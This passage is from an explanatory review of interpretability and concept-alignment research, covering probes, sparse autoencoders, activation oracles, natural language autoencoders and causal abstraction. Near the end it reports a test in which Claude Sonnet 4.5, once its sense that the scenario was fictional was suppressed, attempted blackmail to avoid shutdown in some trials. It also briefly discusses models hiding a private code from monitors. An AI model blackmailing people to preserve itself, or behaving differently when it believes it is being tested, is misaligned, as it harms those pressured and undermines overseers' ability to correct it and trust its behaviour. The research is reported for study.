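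The full simulations gave the same result. When the walker knew about the unlocked buildings, both methods did about equally well. When she didn't know about them and preferred the bakery, the standard method gave a wrong answer with high confidence, while the joint method gave the right one.

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much it can cost to ignore construals. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and no reward is larger than |R|max in size, the policies learned with and without construals differ in total reward by at most

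γ|R|max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁,

where the last term is the largest difference between the true and the simplified transition probabilities. The limit rises steeply as γ approaches 1, but it can be very loose. With γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an open door that Alice takes for a wall, it comes to 180, although no two policies could differ by more than 20. The simulations are therefore better evidence that the harm occurs.

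To see whether people make the same inference, the researchers showed 100 participants replays of the paths and asked whether each walker knew about the openings and which goal the walker preferred. In three of the four scenarios, participants named the right goal 98% or 99% of the time. In the hard one, 70% allowed for what the walker hadn't noticed and named the right goal, while 30% chose the wrong goal, as the standard method did. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's, but because there were only four scenarios, the hard one accounts for most of the difference.

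The joint method also had an easy task, because it only had to determine whether the walker understood one feature of the grid. A real person may simplify a situation in a way that no designer has listed. In the pointers problem, the machine may not even have a variable for the thing the person cares about.

### Learning values from similar cases

A machine that receives direct feedback doesn't have to infer goals from behaviour, but it still has to decide which other cases the feedback applies to. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests whether a machine makes this decision better if it judges similarity as people do.

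They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. In each of 1,000 rounds, a simple learning program chose one of ten actions and received a score close to the average rating that people had given it. The program predicted the score of an untried action from the scores of similar ones, using a fixed table of how alike each pair was. If y is the list of known scores, K the similarities among the known actions and K* their similarities to the new one, the prediction is

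ŷ = K*ᵀK⁻¹y.

With one known action and similarities between 0 and 1, the predicted score is the similarity times the known score. Suppose stealing candy scores −3 on a scale from −3 to 3. A program that rates stealing a quarter as 0.9 similar to stealing candy predicts −2.7. If it rated the similarity as 0.1, it would predict −0.3, a much weaker deterrent to stealing the quarter. Wynn and colleagues showed, under simplifying assumptions, that the error grows as the program's similarities differ more from the teacher's, and that mistakes in K* do more damage than mistakes in K.

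Similarity tables from 20 language models had correlations of between 0.06 and 0.40 with a table of human judgements, so even the most human-like model was far from matching people. Each program learned from 25 of the 50 actions and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

For ratings of morality, programs with more human-like tables scored higher on the new actions (a correlation of 0.63) and took fewer actions rated below 50 (−0.69). As the theory predicted, similarities between old and new actions mattered most. When Wynn and colleagues compared tables on those pairs alone, the correlation with scores was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for pairs of old actions. More human-like tables went with higher scores on new actions for nine of the ten qualities tested, including honesty, fairness and loyalty, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.63. They gave no benefit for the tenth, how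 difficult an action is, which the researchers suspect depends too much on the individual.

Language models differ in many ways, so these correlations don't prove that the similarities caused the better scores. Wynn and colleagues therefore moved each model's table gradually towards the human one, and performance improved for every model. They also ran a control in which one table rated actions as similar if their descriptions had similar lengths, and one reward was simply the length of the description. The results during learning were:

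| Similarity table | Average score, morality | Actions rated below 50 | Average score, length | Actions scoring below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 80 | 38 | 70 | 72 |
| Length of description | 44 | 594 | 80 | 31 |

Human-like similarities helped the program learn human values, but weren't the best choice for an arbitrary task. While learning, the program with the length table took 594 actions that people rated as bad, about 16 times as many as the program with the human table.

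The results for chat models were much weaker. Nine of them played the game in words, and most averaged fewer than one bad action. The correlation between human-like similarities and average score fell to 0.10. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to the models' extensive training on human preferences, which left little room for improvement on such an easy task. The ratings came only from English speakers in the United States, and the actions came from one category of a single ethics dataset. The study is good evidence about programs that must learn values from scratch with a fixed set of similarities, but much weaker evidence about chat models already trained to treat theft as wrong.

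### Which mistakes are near misses?

People organise concepts into broader ones, such as oaks and maples into trees, but similarity ratings don't show how. For many subjects, people have already written such a hierarchy down. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) compare these hierarchies with a model's pattern of confusions. They assume that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar, so a model with human-like categories should confuse an apple with other fruit more often than with a motorcycle.

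The method adds up the probabilities that a classifier gives to the possible answers within each broader category. It then measures uncertainty across the answers and across the categories by entropy, H = −Σ v log v, where the v are the probabilities. If entropy is much lower across the categories, the human category accounts for the model's confusion. In one case study, Boggust and colleagues discuss three images for which a model split its confidence roughly 60/20/20. The table shows how different such splits can be, using illustrative answers.

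| Model's answers | Broader categories | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| oak 60%, maple 20%, willow 20% | trees 100% | 1.37 | 0 |
| shark 60%, whale 20%, dolphin 20% | fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 1.37 | 0.97 |
| elephant 60%, mushroom 20%, lamp 20% | three unrelated categories | 1.37 | 1.37 |

In the first case, the model recognizes a tree and is uncertain only about the species. In the last case, the human hierarchy does not explain the model's confusion. A standard accuracy score does not distinguish between the two cases.

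The model was a small image classifier with 67.7% accuracy across 100 classes. On pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping those classes into "people" removed 74% of its uncertainty. But most of its errors weren't near misses. The model settled on a single class or broader category in nearly half of its decisions, but those decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it spread its confidence over at least four separate concepts.

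A mismatch can also come from a flaw in the human hierarchy. The hierarchy in this study separates sharks from whales because one is a fish and the other a mammal, a distinction that is hard to see in a picture 32 pixels wide. It also requires exactly five classes in every category, which splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups. Medical coders and classification managers who used the method on hospital records found that the records sometimes departed from the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and that the classification itself had known flaws, some of which the organization has recently addressed. Someone who finds a mismatch therefore has to decide whether to change the model, the data or the human categories.

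### Whose concepts should the machine learn?

A written hierarchy or an average of many ratings represents people in general, and individuals may differ from it. *Avoiding Conflict* (2021) discusses the view of the philosopher Diego Marconi, who accepts that experts and laypeople know different things about many words but assumes that speakers share certain everyday words, such as "spoon".

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how far people share the concepts behind their words. Half of the 1,799 participants, all in the United States, answered questions about ten common animals, and half about ten politicians. Each participant had one target, such as a finch, and chose which of two others, such as a whale and a penguin, was more like it. Everyone answered 36 such questions twice.

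People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing. Marti and colleagues then looked for groups of people who answered alike. Their statistical model is weighted toward few groups, but adds one when people differ more than their own inconsistency can explain. With about 100 people per word, this gave 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

Some groups were probably too rare to appear in the sample, so the researchers used a method from ecology for estimating how many species a survey has missed. Its basic version adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number observed, where f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If a sample contained ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 14. Marti and colleagues conclude that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants of its meaning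 in the population. Participants also tended to overestimate how many others would agree with them.

Marti and colleagues' figure for reliability between people is hard to interpret. They report an average of 50%, with a range from 33% to 62%, and say that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But when many people choose between two options, raw agreement between pairs can't average much below 50%, so the 33% must come from some other calculation. The group counts don't depend on this figure, because the model takes its noise level from the 88%.

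The counts also aren't evidence that people disagree about which birds are finches. Two birdwatchers could label every bird identically and still differ about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Their disagreement may not matter for a machine that has to recognise finches, but it matters more for one that extends a judgement from one case to another by similarity, as the machines in the Wynn experiments did. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings of 20 people for each quality, and an average may not match any one person's ratings. A machine that had learned the average human concept of fairness could therefore misapply an individual's instruction to be fair.

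### Teaching people a machine's concepts

The machine may also have useful concepts that no person has. The proposal for two-way translation depends on people being able to learn these concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether they can in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had found that many human chess concepts can be read from its network, although it was never trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in the network that people don't have.

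AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible sequences of moves. For a given position, the researchers took the sequence that AlphaZero preferred and several that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's representation space such that v·z, where z is the list of activations, was higher for the preferred sequence at each step. Among such directions, they chose the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which favours directions that involve few units. The method also allows for plans that avoid something, by requiring v·z to be lower for the preferred sequence.

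Many of these directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. First, they checked whether each concept could be taught to another machine. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The earlier version improved more when trained on a concept's own positions than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

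The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passed was more characteristic of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but a grandmaster might still know it, even if it rarely appears in human games.

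Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
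| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 51 after. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The detour weakens the defence of Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a waste of time. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved two of four puzzles, up from none of four.

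Schut and colleagues call the overall improvement statistically significant, but describe the study as only a proof of concept because it had four participants. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Some of the new puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, without teaching them any particular concept. The researchers think this prompting is less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. They tested for a similar effect in the machine students by training some on random positions, but report no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero games.

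Chess is also a favourable case, because people can check a new idea by playing it out against a strong program. People had no such check in the example of the guarded diamond. Even in chess, the researchers couldn't say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common. They gave the grandmasters only examples of each concept, without a name or definition, and they describe their own accounts of the concepts as incomplete.

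## How is a human concept found inside a neural network?

Researchers can look for a human concept in a network by starting from the concept and searching for its pattern, or by listing the network's patterns first and then trying to name them. They have also begun to train language models to describe a network's activations in English. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack.

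### From a concept to a direction

Suppose a researcher wants to find the concept "French" in a language model. She collects French and English sentences, runs them through the network and records the activations h at one layer. The simplest way to get a direction is to take a difference of means,

d = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the average activation for the French sentences and μ₀ the average for the English ones. Alternatively, she can train a linear probe, which computes the probability that a sentence is French:

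p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w contains one weight for each unit, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts w and b to raise the probability of the correct label. The trained w is the concept's direction. She then checks the probe on sentences that weren't used in training.

These two methods can give different directions. For example, in a layer with two units, the first might respond to both French and sentence length, and the second only to length.

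| Sentence | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| short | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| medium | (5, 3) | (3, 3) |
| long | (7, 5) | (5, 5) |

The means are (5, 3) and (3, 3), so d = (2, 0), which gives the second unit no weight. If she sorts sentences by their position along d, with a cut-off halfway between the means, she mistakes the short French sentence for English and the long English one for French. A probe with w = (4, −4) and b = −4 gives every French sentence a 98% probability of being French and every English one 2%, because subtracting the second unit from the first cancels out length.

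The difference of means shows how the activations change when a sentence becomes French, while the probe shows which combination of units best detects that change. To make an English activation "more French", she should add d. Adding w would also lower the second unit's activation, as if the sentence had become shorter.

Both methods depend on the examples. If all her French sentences came from newspapers and all her English ones from novels, the direction might represent journalism rather than French. She also gets a direction whenever the two averages differ, even if the network encodes French differently in different contexts.

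### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis says that networks do encode many concepts as consistent directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) gave it an exact form in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They considered pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as "king" and "queen". If γ(y) is the vector that a language model uses to score y as the next word, the concept has a linear representation when there is one direction v such that, for every pair,

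γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = αv, with α > 0.

The size of the step, α, can differ between pairs, but its direction must be the same. Park and colleagues gave a matching definition for the activations a text produces. Under this definition, any change that makes the concept more likely in the next word, without affecting unrelated concepts, must be a positive multiple of one direction. They tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 and found that most had roughly consistent directions.

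*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as a claim about whole activations. If a text involves the concepts C₁ to Cₙ, and each concept Cᵢ has its own vector cᵢ, then the activation is the sum of those vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. This would let a researcher study one concept while many others are present.

Real networks fit the hypothesis only approximately. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure how close the fit is, using pictures of red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a shape direction, u_red, and the same subtraction for the blue pictures gives another, u_blue. Their score α, which is unrelated to the α above, is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A score of 1 means the directions are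 parallel, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

The score predicts whether a probe will work in a new context. If a probe learns shape from red pictures, its error rate on blue ones is approximately

Φ( −α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the blue pictures along the probe's direction. If the blue squares and circles are 4σ apart on average, the error is about 2% when α = 1, 16% when α = 0.5 and 50%, the same as guessing, when α = 0. A probe that does well on one kind of text may therefore fail on another even though both contain the concept.

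### How training makes directions parallel

Yang and colleagues also worked out how the score changes during training. Their simplest network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. They divide the variation in its activations into parts, including one that depends only on shape, with strength λ_S, and one that depends on the combination of shape and colour, with strength λ_SC. The combination part might be high for red squares and blue circles and low for the other two classes. If ν = λ_SC / λ_S, then

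α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν),

so the shape directions are parallel when the combination part is absent.

Each part grows at a rate that depends on its strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets, which are the outputs the network is learning to produce. If the targets are just the labels "square" and "red", they contain no combination part. Training then amplifies shape and leaves the combination behind. If ν_x and ν_y are the ratios for the inputs and the targets, the score ends at

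α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

Suppose shape and the combination are equally strong in the inputs, so that ν_x = 1, but the combination is a quarter as strong in the targets. The inputs have a score of 0, the targets have a score of 0.6, and the network ends at 0.33. A deeper network ends closer to the targets, and with three hidden layers the theory gives 0.48. If the weights start small, the score can also be close to 1 for a long time before it falls to its final value.

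In a language model the target is the next word, which can depend on combinations of concepts, so this theory gives no reason to expect perfectly parallel directions. Nonlinear functions weaken the alignment further. Yang and colleagues proved this for two common types of function in very wide networks, then tested it on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model. When they removed one nonlinear function just before the activations they were measuring, the score rose for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as the change from English "man" to Spanish "hombre", but probe accuracy on new examples improved by only about one percentage point on average. The exact solutions cover just two concepts at a time, so they explain why training is likely to produce linear codes but don't prove that any particular concept in a language model has one.

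### Concepts that are not single directions

In its strong form, the hypothesis says that every concept is a direction of its own, and that the distance along it gives the concept's strength. Engels and colleagues (2024) found exceptions in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, day k has the coordinates

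(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Every day is then 0.87 from each of its neighbours, including Sunday from Monday. If the model instead numbered the days from 1 to 7 along a line, Sunday and Monday would be six steps apart. The circle also suits calendar arithmetic, because "two days later" is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day. Engels and colleagues found a similar circle for the months. By changing activations on these circles, they showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used the circles to answer questions about dates.

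A probe for "Monday" could still succeed, since one straight line can separate any day's point on the circle from the other six. But seven separate probes would not reveal the order of the days. The circle is compatible with a weaker hypothesis, in which activations are sums of parts and some parts have two or more dimensions.

Csordás and colleagues (2024) found a more serious exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. Recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a sequence stored each item's position by the size of the activations instead of their direction, with a different scale for each position. The networks were small and the task was artificial, but the result shows that training doesn't always produce a linear code.

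### From activations to a dictionary

A probe can find only concepts that someone thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a long list of candidate features from the activations alone. The list can be much longer than the number of units because a space with many axes has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than axes. If only a few features are active at once, they interfere very little with one another.

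In its basic form, an SAE turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is one feature's direction, usually with a fixed length of 1. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises many or large feature strengths. A higher λ gives fewer active features but usually a worse reconstruction. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest strengths. The training doesn't use human concepts, so the features come without names.

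To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model what the texts have in common. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills et al., 2023) introduced a widely used test of such labels. One model writes a label from the top examples. Another model, given only the label and some new text, predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each word. The label's score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the real activations.

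Bills and colleagues applied this to all 307,200 units in the GPT-2 XL layers they studied, and only about 1,000 labels (0.3%) scored at least 0.8. SAE features are easier to label than units. In Bricken and colleagues' *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a rater who didn't know which was which scored the median feature 12 out of 14 for interpretability and the median unit 0. But labelling remains the slowest and least reliable stage, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

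A good label also doesn't show that the network has learned the concept. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose weights were still random. The automatic labels scored about as well as those for trained models. Even random weights preserve enough of the structure in text for an SAE to find features that respond to recognisable kinds of text.

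### Where the dictionaries fail

The list of concepts that an SAE finds in a network depends on how many features the SAE has. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in an SAE with 512 features. In one with 4,096, it had split into three, which responded to different kinds of base64 text. Splitting can reveal useful distinctions, but because of it, researchers can't tell from an SAE how many concepts there are. They had once hoped that an SAE would recover the network's own list.

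Absorption is harder to spot. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but didn't activate on some words that do, such as "short". To see why, suppose the network represents "starts with S" by a direction u, and the rest of the word "short" by a perpendicular direction w, both of length 1. The activation for "short" is then u + w. A dictionary that contains u and w rebuilds it with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary that contains u and the combined direction (u + w)/√2 rebuilds it just as well with one strength of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that absorbs the first letter. The u feature still responds to "snake" and "sun", so its top examples don't show that it misses "short". Chanin and colleagues found that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity wasn't enough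 to solve the problem.

The features an SAE finds also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B, changing only these weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features in one also appeared in another. SAEs trained with the penalty in the formula above were more consistent than those that keep the k largest strengths. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up the activations, but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the network uses.

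Even very large dictionaries have gaps. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the dictionary's features were never active in a large sample of text.

An SAE that isolates concepts cleanly should at least help people build classifiers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets by comparing probes trained on SAE features with standard methods applied directly to the activations. They included conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a change in the data after training. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement.

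An ordinary probe is therefore the better starting point for a concept that someone can already illustrate with examples. An SAE is more useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes SAEs as valuable and reports early work on a version that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation.

### Asking a language model to describe activations

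SAE features need labels because they are only directions. Pan and colleagues proposed LatentQA in 2024 to get English directly, by training a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of questions. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. To ask about an activation v, they write a prompt that contains a placeholder and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At an early layer they change the placeholder's activation h to

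h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖,

which adds v after scaling it to the same length as h. The oracle then writes an answer.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to give the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on facts that did not appear in the text. In one test, other researchers had trained models to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, it identified a hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

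It did worse at recovering facts about invented people, such as a favourite food, from activations produced by a sentence that gave only the person's name. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Some of the missing facts may not have been readable in the activations. But Karvonen and colleagues also report that oracles often guess wrong, and answer even when they have little basis for it.

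A correct description can also be misleading. An activation contains a lot of information about the words that produced it, so an oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, describing what the model read rather than what it worked out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that this doesn't always happen. Three models with different secrets received the same text, and their activations produced three different answers, which could not have come from reconstructing the text alone.

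Later work has improved oracles more in convenience than in ability. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training data and let the oracle read more layers to reduce vague and invented answers. They call the gains in capability marginal. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that some oracles are overconfident, and describes a remedy that samples several answers and keeps only those that agree often enough. This doesn't help if the oracle consistently misses something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to report a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

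### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and nobody has such answers for most of what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by using two language models. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation. Training rewards both for reducing

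L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ],

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. Both first learn from summaries of the preceding text that Claude wrote, since without this step the descriptions are nonsense. The summaries alone let the reconstructor account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raises this to 60–80%.

This has the same weakness as the back-translation check in *Alignment as Translation*, because the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so a code hidden in the exact wording is unlikely. A code that consistently swapped "cat" and "dog" would still pass these tests, but it is less likely because both models start from ordinary summaries and a further penalty discourages the verbaliser from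 drifting too far from normal language.

Invented details are a more immediate problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. False claims remained common throughout training. Broad claims about a text's theme were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more reliable than those that appeared once. Removing a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The researchers could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they had no such check for claims about what the model believed.

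A description can also identify an activation without explaining much about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions were specific enough to identify the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) shows, using the small open model Qwen3-8B, that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful descriptions either. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did guess the age or native language of a text's author, or the period of a book, more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. All the abilities tested improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, reconstruction kept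 improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematical problem and when a book was written.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. When they did this throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims by becoming vague. For example, it described an announcement about Korean-language students as an "academic event or presentation". A short period of rewards at the end of training improved accuracy with much less vagueness, but it still reduced the verbaliser's ability to report concepts the researchers had inserted into the activations.

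### Which concepts can a model put into words?

A language model may also be unable to report some of the concepts in its own activations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude models by asking which activation patterns, on average, make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

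Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ affects the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of such effects, with one entry for each pair of numbers. They averaged it over positions in 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], for t′ at or after t.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list reflects what a pattern generally makes the model ready to produce, rather than its effect in one sentence. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers included "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps succeeded in 70% of trials across 50 such questions.

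Gurnee and colleagues then compared these directions with concept vectors built without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, a difference of means like the one for French. They split each vector into a part made from up to 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. But when the model had chosen an item from a category, such as a sport, and the researchers swapped in another, swapping the word part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even when the two parts were the same size.

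A probe or difference of means may therefore find a direction that consists mostly of information the model can use but can't report. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. The model then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width while the lens showed no numbers. The numbers appeared when the researchers asked the model how long a line was.

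The lens can also reveal concepts that a model doesn't mention. In a test where a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of trials in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials.

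The lens has one direction for each entry in the model's vocabulary, so it can miss a concept that takes several entries to write. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases by scoring how well each candidate phrase matches an activation. Number words are in the lens's vocabulary, but Gurnee and colleagues got particularly poor results when they exchanged them. They can't tell whether the model handles small numbers by other means or represents them in directions the lens doesn't capture.

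## How can one tell whether a network uses the concept?

A probe reads activations without changing them, so it can find a concept that has no effect on what the network does. A small adding network shows how this happens. It takes three numbers, a, b and c, and has three hidden units,

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = c, h₃ = a,

and its output is h₁ + h₂. A probe on the third unit recovers a perfectly, but that unit has no outgoing weight, so its value can't affect the answer.

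In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained it to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences full of words like "every", "no" and "some". One step is to work out how the objects of the two sentences are related. For example, an odd idea is always an idea, but not the other way round.

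Probes could read this relation at nearly all the places in BERT that the researchers examined. Some of that success might have come from the probes memorising, so the researchers subtracted the accuracy of probes trained on random labels, and the pattern stayed the same. But when they changed the activations, they found only a few places where the relation affected the answer.

### Steering and ablation

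The simplest ways to change activations are steering and ablation. If d is a direction of length 1 that might stand for a concept, steering adds some amount α of it, and ablation removes whatever amount is there:

steering: h′ = h + αd

ablation: h′ = h − (d·h)d

If adding a "French" direction makes a language model switch to French, the direction can control the output. If removing the direction, which is called ablation, makes the model worse at French, the model was relying on something in that direction. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for "fake" and "fictional" in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

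Neither method shows exactly what a direction holds. When the adding network receives (1, 2, 3), its hidden units are (3, 3, 1) and its answer is 6. Adding 5 to either the first or the second unit raises the answer to 11, and setting either to 0 lowers it to 3. So the first two units affect the answer and the third doesn't, but these experiments don't show which of the two holds a + b and which holds c.

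Steering can also put a network into a state that no real input produces. Grant and colleagues call such states divergent in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Some divergence is harmless because it has no effect on later layers. Other divergence changes the output through a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use, and the experimenter may mistake this mechanism for the usual one.

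The results of ablating a direction can be hard to interpret. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models can compensate for a missing component, so a model may perform well without a direction it normally uses. Performance may also drop because the direction carries other information that the task requires.

### When does an algorithm describe a network?

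To find out what a unit holds, a researcher needs a hypothesis about the steps of the calculation. For the adding network, the hypothesis might be an algorithm that first computes S = a + b and then S + c. A simple causal model like this is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network.

The definition uses two maps. The first, τ, translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, for example by reading S from the first hidden unit. The second, ω, translates interventions, so that "set h₁ to 9" becomes "set S to 9". The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every input x and every intervention I that ω covers,

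τ( L_I(x) ) = H_ω(I)( τ(x) ).

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it finish and translates the result. On the right, she translates the input first and then intervenes on the algorithm. If c is 3 and she sets h₁ to 9, both routes give 12. The translation discards detail, such as the value of the unused third unit. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) compare this to describing a computer by the program it runs instead of the bits in its memory.

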